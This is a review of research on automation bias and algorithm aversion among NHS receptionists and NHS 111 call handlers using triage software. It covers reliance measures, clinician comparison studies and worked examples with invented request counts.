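# Automation bias and distrust among non-clinical health staff who use AI recommendations

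## What automation bias is and how it is measured at the front desk

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output in place of one's own checking, even when other information contradicts it. At a general practice, for example, software may mark a patient's online request "routine", and a receptionist then has to accept or change that label. Accepting a correct label saves time, but if the receptionist accepts a wrong one, a patient who needed a call within the hour may wait a week. Some staff make the opposite error and overrule correct labels. Researchers have studied these errors for about thirty years, mostly with pilots, clinicians, students and online volunteers, and hardly at all with receptionists.

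The receptionist's task here is triage, which means sorting requests for care by urgency and sending each to a suitable service. Under-triage means rating a request as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Most English practices now have online request systems, according to The Healthcare Today Podcast's *Making AI work for GPs and patients*, and dozens of forms can arrive at once.

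### Who the staff are and what the software recommends

Non-clinical front-line staff are the receptionists, call handlers and care navigators who deal with patients first and have no clinical qualification. Care navigators steer patients towards the right service. *Building stronger primary care with AI* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the general-practice journal BJGP Open, describes how care navigation and triage staff spend much of their time reading online submissions, assessing urgency and matching requests to available appointments.

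A decision support system is software that recommends a decision to a person, using fixed rules or machine learning. At the front desk it may suggest how urgent a request is, which team should take it and whether the patient needs a phone call or a visit. Other tools estimate which patients are likely to miss an appointment, so that staff can send a reminder or rearrange the schedule. Smith and colleagues cite an NHS pilot of such a tool that reported 30% fewer missed appointments over six months. That figure does not measure how often staff acted on a prediction or whether they were right to. AI may soon sort some requests before staff see them. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports a plan for AI in the NHS App to direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or a hospital emergency department.

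Smith and colleagues found "limited empirical research" on how non-clinical staff use these tools. Their paper is an editorial, not a systematic search, but the wider literature gives little reason to doubt them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them relied on lay people or online crowd workers. Like receptionists, these participants have no clinical training, but they differ in most other ways that might matter. A receptionist handles similar requests every day, often knows the patient, and hears about it when something goes wrong.

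### Errors of commission and omission

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) wrote about it in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, when flight computers had begun to diagnose faults and recommend actions as well as fly the aircraft. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the group's formal definition, which describes automated cues serving as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's answer instead of examining the evidence.

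Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, a receptionist books a routine appointment because the software labelled the request "routine", although the patient mentioned chest pain in the third line. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the software normally flags urgent requests but misses this one, and nobody reads the line about chest pain.

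Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. They had to track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. On the six missed events, students with the aid responded correctly 65% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. But students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Counting only the errors an aid introduces therefore doesn't show whether it is worth having.

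Similar errors appear in health care. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with prescribing software in which correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software.

A receptionist who wrongly accepts a "routine" label could be making either kind of error. It is a commission error if the software assigned the label after assessing the request, and an omission error if "routine" is just the default when no alarm fires. The label is reassuring in both cases, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias among clinicians is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If that holds for receptionists, under-triage is the error to watch for.

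It is less clear whether machine learning causes more automation bias than fixed rules do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a plausible concern that people accept the output of text-generating models more readily because it is fluent and sounds confident. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias, means rejecting or avoiding algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. An override is any decision by a user, good or bad, to depart from the system's recommendation. Uptake means whether an organisation or a worker uses a tool at all, so a practice can have full uptake of a triage tool even if its receptionists routinely change the labels it assigns.

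### Why a trust score is a poor guide to behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a typical one, in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". Reliance is what a person does with a recommendation, and researchers measure it by whether the person follows it. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

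Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that research has generally found that trust in AI increases reliance on it. But trust does not always predict behaviour. In their example, a bank customer distrusts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best choice available. Someone who trusts an adviser in general may also reject a particular piece of advice.

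Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A receptionist with forty requests waiting may think poorly of the software and still accept its labels. Skitka's students underrated their aid, estimating that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. University students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics.

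Trust scores would have a further limitation even if they predicted reliance perfectly, because more trust should make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Among 199 online volunteers, Schemmer and colleagues found that those who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct suggestions and less likely to resist its incorrect ones, though both effects were small. So a practice that surveys its receptionists and finds high trust has learned very little about whether they catch mistakes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on AI use, also concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

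### Two measures of reliance

Counting how often staff accept the software's recommendations is not enough to measure automation bias. If the software wrongly labels a request "routine" and the receptionist agrees, the label may have changed a correct judgement, which is automation bias, or the receptionist might have chosen "routine" anyway, which is not. The record looks the same in both cases.

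Schemmer and colleagues separate the two by asking for an answer before showing the advice. They then set aside every case where the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on, and compute two shares from the disagreements:

*Relative AI reliance* = cases in which the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

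*Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person can score badly on both. Low relative self-reliance indicates automation bias, while low relative AI reliance indicates that people ignored help they needed.

In their experiment, volunteers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a machine-learning classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among the 100 people who saw the advice without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. These people mostly kept their first answers, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9%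 after it. These percentages can't be assumed to hold at a reception desk, where the advice would be right far more often and the task involves less guessing.

Asking people for an initial answer probably reduces the very bias under study, because they may cling to an answer they have committed to, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead separated the two answers by two weeks. Their 28 pathology experts first estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images without AI, then repeated the task with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment at a rate of about 7%.

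Most front-desk software shows the suggestion immediately, in some products with a single button to approve it, and stores the label the receptionist finally chose. Neither measure can be calculated from such a log because it does not include the receptionist's answer before seeing the suggestion. A practice could have staff label a sample of requests with the suggestion hidden, but it would also need a clinician to decide which labels were right.

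Recording only whether staff accept or reject a recommendation describes their work crudely. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper about clinicians, that people often take part of a recommendation or let it prompt some other action. If a receptionist accepts the software's recommendation of "routine" and then asks the nurse to glance at the form, the log shows the acceptance but not the check.

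### An invented example with 1,000 requests

In this invented example, a practice receives 1,000 requests, each urgent or routine. The software labels 920 correctly and 80 wrongly. The receptionist accepts 60 of the 80 wrong labels and rejects 92 of the 920 right ones. Without the software, the receptionist would have labelled 50 of those 80 requests and 700 of the other 920 correctly. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong one always results in the right one.

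| | Software right (920) | Software wrong (80) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist accepts the label | 828 | 60 | 888 |
| Correct decisions, receptionist alone | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Correct decisions, receptionist with software | 828 | 20 | 848 |
| Correct decisions, software alone | 920 | 0 | 920 |

The receptionist agrees with the software on 88.8% of requests. With the software, correct decisions rise from 750 to 848, but automation bias is still present. On the 80 requests that the software got wrong, the receptionist's correct decisions fall from 50 to 20, while on the other requests they rise by 128. An auditor who counted commission errors would find 60, twice the number that the software caused, because the receptionist would have got 30 of them wrong without it.

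Suppose also that the receptionist never abandons a first answer that the software shares. Relative self-reliance is then 20 out of 50, or 40%, and relative AI reliance is 128 out of 220, or 58%. The receptionist too often switches to the software's answer after being right and too often keeps the first answer after being wrong. Neither problem is visible in the agreement rate.

Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the range of accuracy that any given agreement rate allows. With software that is 92% accurate and agreement of 88.8%, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 80.8% to 96.8%. A receptionist who accepts all 80 wrong labels and rejects 112 right ones would score the lowest, and one who catches all 80 and rejects only 32 right ones would score the highest. Someone who rejected the same number of labels at random would score about 82.6%, so the receptionist in the example, at 84.8%,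 is only slightly better than chance at telling right labels from wrong ones. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate could not distinguish between these people, or tell whether a receptionist was showing automation bias or improving on the software.

The last row of the table shows that accepting every label would have given 920 correct decisions, 72 more than the receptionist achieved by checking. But the table gives every mistake equal weight, so this result alone is not a reason for the practice to stop checking. If the 20 wrong labels that the receptionist caught included a few heart attacks marked "routine", and the 92 needless overrides mostly gave people with sore throats an earlier appointment, the checking did more good than harm.

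## NHS 111 call handlers and the NHS Pathways software

NHS 111 is England's telephone line for health problems that are urgent but not life-threatening. It takes more than 50,000 calls a day, and most of its call handlers have no clinical training. They use a decision support system called NHS Pathways, which gives them questions to ask and then recommends where the patient should go and how soon. The system uses fixed rules written by its developers, not machine learning, so the same answers lead to the same recommendation. Researchers have studied NHS 111 call handlers since the service was new.

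### How a call reaches a recommendation

In *Interactional misalignment in the UK NHS111 healthcare telephone triage service*, Morgan and Muskett (2020) divided recorded calls into four phases. The handler first takes the caller's contact details and then asks for a brief reason for the call. From the reply, the handler has to pick out a main symptom, which determines the questions that appear next. These are meant to be answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the first ones check for emergencies such as heavy bleeding or severe difficulty breathing. Finally, the handler tells the caller the outcome and explains what to do if the symptoms get worse.

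Staff call this outcome a disposition. It combines a type of service with a time limit, such as "emergency department within four hours". *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that the handler keeps asking questions until they reach a symptom they cannot safely exclude. The most dangerous possibilities come first, so callers in effect get the most urgent disposition that their answers have not ruled out.

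The handler can then book an appointment, send an ambulance or transfer the call to a clinical adviser, usually a nurse or paramedic. Some answers trigger a transfer, and handlers can also ask for help. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* that about 24% of calls go straight to emergency care and 15% end in self-care advice. About half go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician typically phones the patient back and triages the problem again.

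NHS 111 call handlers enter the answers that Pathways uses, whereas a receptionist's machine-learned triage tool usually reads the patient's own words. Fixed rules also fail in consistent ways that an experienced handler can learn, but a machine-learned label may change with seemingly unimportant differences in wording. Little can therefore be inferred about AI tools from NHS 111 error rates. But in both settings, someone without clinical training must decide whether to question a recommendation about urgency while other patients wait.

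### How handlers manage risk

For *The work, workforce, technology and organisational implications of the ‘111’ single point* (2014), Turnbull, Pope and colleagues observed five NHS 111 sites for 356 hours in 2011 and 2012, when the service was new, and held six focus groups with 47 handlers, clinicians and managers. Handlers were formally expected to identify the most important symptom and let the software direct the assessment. Inexperienced handlers worked much like this, but experienced handlers did considerably more.

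Call handlers sometimes reworded the software's questions. One complained that everyone says yes when asked about a "ripping or tearing" pain, and had learned to ask in other ways. The software supplies background information for this purpose, and handlers may use their own words if they keep the clinical meaning. Handlers also probed callers' answers. If a parent agrees that a child is "floppy and lifeless", the handler has to send an ambulance. One handler described chatting to the parent a little longer to find out whether the child was really like a ragdoll or just sleepy. If the child turns out to be sleepy, the disposition changes without the handler overriding the software.

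This freedom also carries a risk. One handler, who spoke very fast, admitted that he knew the pathway so well that he might miss something. Another reported rarely following a pathway to the end. Getting ahead of the script in this way is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

Handlers also passed some of the risk to other people. *Risk work in NHS 111* (Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues, 2017), which draws on the same fieldwork, describes handlers as balancing patient safety against the need to ration scarce services. They deferred some of these decisions to clinicians and some to callers. For example, handlers repeated the caller's description back, which checked that they had understood but also left the caller responsible for saying which symptom was the worst.

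Handlers usually needed a clinician to override a disposition, though some organisations gave them more autonomy than others. At most sites, clinical advisers had a say over dispositions, especially ambulances. In one case, a woman had already made three emergency or 111 calls that day, and an ambulance had attended. The clinical adviser told staff to put her through as a case for a doctor instead, because "we can't keep sending crews".

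Turnbull and colleagues also surveyed staff, and 216 of the 529 in the call centres replied. Handlers trusted the software more than clinical staff did, although many staff believed it was risk-averse. A handler could evidently trust the software and still expect it to send too many people to hospital.

### Whether handler and software are one unit

The same research group compared NHS Pathways to the "hubots" of a Swedish television drama, humanoid robots that replace human workers but need constant human attention. *Using the concept of hubots to understand the work* draws on about 900 hours of observation in eight emergency and urgent care services. The group mainly argues that the software replaced some labour and created more. Clerical staff took over work that nurses and doctors had done, but their calls took longer, they had to repeat the training with each update, and every site needed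 clinicians to supervise. Handlers also had to calm frightened callers and put up with abusive ones.

The paper restates an argument by Pope and colleagues (2014), who likened the handler and the software to a cyborg. Neither can triage a call without the other, so it makes little sense to study either alone. If that is right, the standard measures of reliance do not fit this job. Relative self-reliance, for instance, requires a first answer that the worker reached without advice. A 111 handler may never have one, because handlers form their view of the call while working through the software's questions, and the disposition depends partly on what they typed.

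Handlers sometimes have their own view of a case. One told the researchers that it was rewarding to have a hunch that a caller was really ill and bring in a nurse, who could upgrade the case and get an ambulance sent. In another call, the software recommended taking a child to the emergency department, but the parent did not want to. The handler repeated the recommendation, guessed that the software had produced it because the patient was a child, and called over a supervisor. The call then went to a nurse. The first handler disagreed with the software, while the second seems to have trusted that there was a good reason for its recommendation. Treating the handler and the software as a single unit would hide this difference, which is the one that matters for automation bias.

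### When the script and the conversation diverge

Morgan and Muskett examined how wrong information gets into the software. They obtained 40 ordinary calls from one regional provider and all of its serious incidents from the two years to February 2016, and analysed selected passages turn by turn. They found frequent misalignment, meaning that the caller and the handler were pursuing different aims. The handler can see what information the software needs next, but the caller cannot, and answers as people do in ordinary conversation.

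In one call, a handler asked someone with abdominal pain whether passing wind eased it. The caller replied that the pain moved around and went up into the chest. Chest pain is a priority in NHS Pathways, so the handler asked a series of questions about it, and the caller gave hedged answers. The call ended with an ambulance, although the caller had said that the pain was currently in the stomach. In another call, someone with chronic lung disease rang because a nebuliser had broken. The software has to start from a symptom, and the handler settled on breathlessness. That call also ended with an ambulance.

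Misalignment can also hide an emergency. A caller reported that a girl had come home from school feeling sick and now had blurred vision and poor balance, but did not mention her existing serious condition. None of the later questions covered it, and the case became a serious incident.

These calls show how an error can arise without anyone being careless, but not how often this happens, because the sample deliberately included serious incidents and a wide variety of other calls. Morgan and Muskett also avoided judging whether the ambulances were clinically appropriate, and a broken nebuliser can be dangerous for someone who depends on it.

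### How often clinicians reach a different decision

In late 2014 a call centre covering Cambridgeshire and Peterborough brought in GPs to check its handlers' referrals to accident and emergency (A&E) departments. When the software recommended A&E and no clinical adviser had been involved, a GP phoned the patient back. Anderson and Roland (2015) report on 1,474 of these calls in *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred*. The GPs agreed with 27.1% of the referrals. They chose an out-of-hours clinic or a minor injuries unit for 45.2%, and self-care or some other plan for 27.8%.

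Only four GPs took part, and they could often see the patient's medical record. Nobody followed up the patients to find out which assessment had been right. The design was also bound to find only over-triage, because the GPs did not review any calls that the software had rated as less urgent.

In *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023) analysed 98,946 calls that NHS 111 had passed to urgent care providers, where nurses triaged them again. The nurses lowered the urgency of 74% and raised it for 12%. Of the calls that handlers had passed on as needing care within one hour, the nurses downgraded 92% and judged that 17% needed only self-care. They also judged that 9% of the calls first rated as needing care within 24 hours needed it within two hours. Calls about chest pain and breathlessness were the most likely to be upgraded.

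The nurses' decisions were also an unreliable standard for comparison. They all used the same software, but which nurse took the call was the strongest predictor of whether the urgency changed.

Sexton, Grimley and colleagues then linked the same calls to hospital records for the next 24 hours. Among patients who went to an emergency department, the handlers and their software had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, compared with 80.4% for the nurses. The handlers and software therefore missed fewer of these patients, but they also raised many more false alarms. Of the patients they rated as needing care within two hours, 21% went to an emergency department, compared with 46% of those the nurses rated that way. The comparison probably makes the nurses look more accurate than they were, because they spoke to the patients last and their advice would have influenced who went.

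Cautious triage still misses some seriously ill patients. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 patients, of whom 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days. NHS 111 had directed 310 of those 1,200 to self-care or a non-urgent assessment, though some of the 310 may have become seriously ill only later.

The gap between handlers and clinicians is largest in calls about children. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 972,221 calls about under-16s in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. When a clinician was involved, 31% of calls ended in advice to care for the child at home, compared with 0.9% when only a non-clinical handler was involved. Handlers working alone sent ambulances in 5.3% of calls, compared with 2.4% when a clinician was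 involved.

Turnbull and colleagues noted that handlers commonly transferred calls to a clinical adviser for home advice, so a call already heading for self-care could end up in the clinicians' figures. The 0.9% is therefore not a measure of handlers' caution, although the study does not show how much of the gap these transfers explain. Referrals to emergency departments differed much less between the two groups, at 9.7% for handlers alone and 8.4% with a clinician. Children who attended on a clinician's advice were somewhat more likely to be admitted (odds ratio 1.2).

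The measured amount of over-triage also depends on who is judging. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) examined 3.6 million calls about adults. Among those who went to an emergency department on NHS 111's advice, only 16.5% were non-urgent, meaning that they received no test, treatment or referral that required a full emergency department. The GPs in Cambridgeshire, by contrast, would have kept 73% of their patients away from emergency departments. The two studies covered different places and patients, but they also used different standards, and a hospital may well run tests on someone whom a GP would have reassured.

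### Cautious rules, handlers' answers or deference

Over-triage at NHS 111 has at least three possible explanations. The rules may be cautious, handlers may enter answers that make the problem look worse than it is, or handlers may accept dispositions they had reason to doubt. Only the last resembles automation bias, and it cannot cause over-triage by itself because the error must first come from the rules or the answers.

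The rules are certainly part of the explanation. Anderson and Roland state that the software is designed to give risk-averse results when non-clinicians use it. This design leads to some over-triage, but it is reasonable for a telephone service whose staff cannot examine the patient or judge an unusual case.

The best evidence that handlers' answers matter comes from comparing handlers who used the same rules. Turnbull and colleagues found that new handlers often had high rates of ambulance dispositions, and attributed this partly to a lack of practice in probing and translating. However, they give no figures, and new handlers may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they asked a clinician to step in. The stomach-pain call shows how one answer can redirect an assessment, but it is a single case.

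There is very little direct evidence that call handlers defer to the software. Many staff thought it was risk-averse and kept following it, but they had little choice. None of these studies recorded which disposition the handler would have chosen without the software, so they cannot show how often it changed a handler's mind.

The outcome studies can't separate the three explanations because each study changed several things at once. The GPs in Cambridgeshire had medical training and could use their own judgement instead of following the software. The nurses studied by Sexton and colleagues also had clinical training, but they used a different program, Odyssey, and spoke to the patient later. The clinicians in the children's study used NHS Pathways but were free to diverge from it. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the caution came mainly from the handlers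 or the algorithm.

A replay experiment could better separate the effect of handlers' answers from that of the software's rules. Suppose a panel of doctors listens to recorded calls and finds 100 unnecessary referrals to A&E. Clinicians then enter their own answers into the same version of NHS Pathways, and the software gives a less urgent disposition in 30 of them. The handlers' answers would account for those 30 referrals, and the rules for the other 70. The answers might account for more than 30, since clinicians listening to a recording cannot ask the caller further questions.

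A separate test for deference would ask handlers, just before the disposition appeared, to write down where they would send the patient. If they had chosen something less urgent in 40 of the 100 calls and then accepted A&E, those 40 would be possible cases of deference. Researchers would still have to ask the handlers why they accepted it, because they may have been following orders.

### Whether obedience counts as automation bias

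Two handlers could hear the same call from someone with stomach ache, send an ambulance for different reasons, and leave identical records. One might think the ambulance is unnecessary but have no authority to cancel it, while the other might assume that the software must be right.

There is a good case that the first handler shows no bias. Automation bias means relying on software instead of checking its result, and this handler did check. The employer had given the decision to someone else, so calling the handler's obedience a bias would blame them for a rule they did not make. The employer may have been right to do so, since a handler without clinical training who overruled dispositions on instinct could easily miss an emergency. Morgan and Muskett point out that handlers, unlike nurses, cannot use discretion when the software's result looks wrong.

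Morgan and Muskett describe a review by Rees and colleagues (2017) of safety incidents involving sick children, many of them from NHS 111. When a protocol failed to detect how ill a child was, the incident reports criticised staff, who had no clinical training, for not using critical thinking. An employer that requires handlers to follow the software can't reasonably fault them for doing so.

A handler who notices that the software is wrong but obeys a rule against overriding it arguably also shows automation bias. The patient gets the same unnecessary ambulance or missed emergency as if the handler had noticed nothing, and if automation bias is defined by behaviour, both handlers have made a commission error. The rule may also wear down the habit of checking, so that after a few years the first handler no longer notices mistakes. That is plausible, though the NHS 111 research did not test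 it. Even under the rule, handlers can reword a question, probe an answer or bring in a nurse. A handler who hears that the pain is in the stomach and does none of these things has neglected a check that the employer allowed.

Whether a call handler who accepts the software's disposition is showing automation bias depends on what the handler was free to do. If only a clinician may change the disposition, accepting it is required compliance. It is automation bias if the handler could have questioned the disposition and had information that contradicted it, but deferred to the software anyway. The same handler can do both in one shift. In an intermediate case, a handler doubts the disposition and could ask a nurse, but says nothing because the queue is long or the nurse is impatient. Although the software has not misled this handler, the patient is no better off than if it had.

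The same distinction applies to receptionists who use AI. If a practice forbids them from lowering the urgency the software assigns, they will accept nearly all of its "urgent" labels, and their agreement will not be evidence of automation bias.

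## Receptionists and AI triage in general practice

Unlike NHS 111 callers, patients who contact a general practice often fill in an online form themselves, which a receptionist reads later. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in England submitted about 2.7 million of these forms in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Some online systems now suggest how urgent each form is, and a receptionist may be the first person to see the suggestion. No published study appears to report how often receptionists override these suggestions.

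### What receptionists do with online forms

Stockwell, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of the general practice receptionist role and online services*, observed eight English practices for 45 to 76 hours each in 2021 and 2022. Receptionists monitored email, online triage forms and apps as well as answering the phone. Some patients wrote in because they thought this would bypass the receptionist, but receptionists read the messages. A prescription clerk described checking several inboxes because patients sent repeat prescription requests under the wrong heading, "ask the practice a question". Staff therefore often have to work out what a form is about before they can judge its urgency.

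Ban, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, reviewed 29 UK studies and found that when appointments ran short, receptionists often had to decide on clinical grounds who most needed one. In two of the studies, GPs regarded this work as non-clinical. Receptionists were confident about administrative tasks but anxious about clinical ones. That anxiety might lead a receptionist to accept the AI triage software's label, because the responsibility then seems shared, or to mark every doubtful form as urgent. Nobody seems to have tested which response is more common.

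Few receptionists receive training in triage. Ban and colleagues found only three studies that described training for specific urgent problems, namely stroke and domestic violence. During the pandemic, practices had to adopt "total triage", in which every patient seeking clinical contact first gives a reason, but the mandate came without extra training for staff. *Understanding the invisible workforce* (Litchfield, Burrows and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 70 receptionists in 2016 and 2017, of whom 25.7% had received training in basic triage and 72.9% in customer service. The target was 383 replies, so these percentages are rough, and they predate the pandemic.

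Staff training in online systems was inconsistent in the practices that Stockwell and colleagues visited. One receptionist described learning the systems as largely "self-taught", and an apprentice had learned from two colleagues who did the same task differently. Some suppliers gave a training session when a system was new, but staff who missed it or joined later got none. Another receptionist had no time to read emails about updates to an app. If practices introduce AI triage in the same way, some staff using it will not know which requests it was designed to assess.

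Online forms also remove some of the evidence that receptionists use to spot an emergency. In *The first clinical decision of the day*, an opinion piece, the retired GP Goldie (2026) describes a receptionist who hears a caller losing her breath mid-sentence and fetches a doctor before the patient's notes have loaded. When a patient writes on a form that they feel "a bit breathless", the receptionist has only the words that the software has already processed. This makes a wrong label harder to notice, although a receptionist who knows the patient may still have an advantage. They may remember, for example, that this patient never contacts the practice unless something is seriously wrong.

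### A triage tool with one-click approval

*Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of AI triage at the front desk. The researchers, from Swansea and Cardiff universities, followed the introduction of a triage tool at several UK practices in late 2023. Patients chose one of about 100 questionnaires, each covering a type of complaint. Fixed rules, written with clinical advice, then turned their answers into three suggestions: which team should take the request, whether to offer a visit, video call, phone call or text reply, and how urgently to act.

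A second component compared anything the patient typed with a list of worrying phrases, allowing for inexact matches. It could raise the urgency but not lower it. Suppose a patient fills in the questionnaire for an ear infection and adds that his chest feels tight. The rules might suggest a routine appointment for the ear symptoms, and the phrase about his chest could then raise the urgency. The tool used language processing, but its recommendations came mostly from fixed rules, so the results may not apply to tools that learn from past decisions.

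Staff could approve all three suggestions with one click, but had to choose a new value for each field they disagreed with. Agreeing was therefore easier. This design is sensible if most suggestions are right, but it gives a hurried receptionist little reason to read the form closely. Practices could require a second look at some requests, though this would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

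The tool made no suggestion when the questionnaire gave its rules too little information, or when the developer had not yet connected an updated questionnaire to it. It was also supposed to ignore certain requests, such as reviews of existing medication, but its phrase matching sometimes produced suggestions for these anyway. Staff could not easily predict which requests the tool would assess. A receptionist who took a blank field to mean that nothing was wrong would be making an omission error, though Wilson and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

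The developer had worked closely with a few busy practices where doctors took turns triaging large numbers of requests, and built a fast screen for them. Other practices gave the decision to clinically trained staff who were not doctors, and some to administrative staff with clinical oversight and support. An administrator may need to ask a question or find a nurse before deciding, and a screen designed for a doctor's quick judgement helps little with that.

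Sometimes one person approved the suggestion and another booked the appointment. Booking often meant contacting the patient to agree a time, which gave the practice a second chance to discover that something was wrong. But the second person saw a decision that a colleague had already approved, and may have had less reason to question it than if it had come straight from the software.

Some practices used the tool heavily, while at others the researchers struggled to find anyone using the new workflow. Some practices received few online requests, while others received so many that they closed the online form after a set number of requests or a short period. The launch was also delayed from spring to late autumn, so practices had to learn the system as their busiest season began. Low uptake under these conditions is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because staff cannot reject recommendations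 they never see.

### Accuracy, explanations and lost skills

Wilson and colleagues timed staff before and after the tool arrived, compared the patterns of their decisions and interviewed them. They found that the tool might save time, depending on how a practice had worked before, but they saw no evidence that accuracy had changed. They had no definitive record of which decisions were right, so staff could have become somewhat better or worse at triage without the researchers detecting it. They also don't report how often staff changed the tool's suggestions.

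The developer was proud that the rules were open to inspection. After an incident, an investigator could re-enter the patient's answers and see which rules had produced the suggestion, but staff did not see this reasoning while they were deciding. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the tool's transparency could not improve the decision itself. A receptionist looking at a "routine" label would not know whether the rules had considered and discounted the patient's chest pain or missed it.

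They also warned that practices might lose skills in two ways. Staff who rely on the software may get worse at judging requests themselves, and practices may stop recruiting for skills they no longer consider essential. The change in recruitment could make automation bias harder to detect, since fewer colleagues would recognise a wrong label. Patients might not notice either, particularly if they were getting appointments sooner. The loss of skills is a reasonable worry, but the evaluation was too short to measure any of this.

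### How new names for urgency changed decisions

Before the suggestions could work, the practices had to change how they recorded urgency. They replaced the eight time-based labels staff had been using, such as "24-hour", "3-day" and "2-week", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". The proportion of requests in each category shifted significantly before the software had influenced any decision. It should have stayed about the same, because each old label corresponded to one of the new ones.

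Wilson and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that receptionists are happy to offer an appointment labelled "2-week", which describes its timing, but reluctant to call a problem "routine", which sounds like a judgement about the patient. Having only three labels also removes the intermediate choices that people use when they are unsure.

Whatever its cause, the shift could easily make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose staff put 100 of every 1,000 requests into the old categories that correspond to "urgent". After the labels change, they label 150 as urgent, and this number stays the same when the practice turns on the AI suggestions. A comparison of the start and end of the project would show 50 more urgent requests per 1,000. Readers might conclude that staff were following the software, even though the new wording caused the whole increase. To isolate the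 software's effect, a study would need to include practices that use the same labels without seeing the AI suggestions.

### Patchs and the problem of unchanged labels

A trial of Patchs, an online consultation system made by the company Spectra Analytics, has a comparison group. Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis (2024) describe the trial plan in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*. When they wrote it, about 1,000 English practices used Patchs, and about 200 of those had turned on its AI triage. Receptionists usually review patients' forms first, deal with what they can and pass the rest to other staff.

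Patients describe their problem to Patchs in their own words, and a machine-learning model labels the form as an emergency, urgent or routine. An emergency could harm the patient if it isn't resolved within 24 hours, and an urgent problem could if it isn't resolved within 48 hours. Forms with either label get a coloured flag and move to the top of the inbox. The software also fills in the triage decision, which staff can change, and leaving it unchanged counts as agreement.

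The developers trained the first version on 43,998 forms from 52 practices, treating the urgency flags applied by staff as the right answers. The model therefore learned to predict what staff would decide, including any mistakes they made consistently. In tests on forms it had not seen, it detected 84% of those that staff had marked as urgent or emergencies. Later, at 14 practices that adopted the tool early, it detected 94%, again measured against staff decisions. If staff at those practices could already see the model's labels, some of the improvement may have come from staff accepting them rather than from better predictions.

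The trial's main measure of accuracy has the same weakness. Brown and colleagues count a label as correct if staff leave it unchanged. They point out that no definitive test exists for the urgency of a problem that patients describe in their own words, so they had to use human judgement as the standard. But an unchanged label may mean either that a receptionist read the form and agreed or that nobody checked it.

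In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forms, 65 are truly urgent or emergencies, close to the 6.5% that staff marked that way in earlier Patchs data. The software flags 55 of them and wrongly labels the other 10 "routine". Staff keep all 55 correct flags, but practices differ in how many of the 10 missed forms they catch.

| Missed forms that staff catch | Urgent forms the study would count | Measured detection rate | True detection rate |
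|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 7 | 62 | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| 0 | 55 | 100% | 84.6% |

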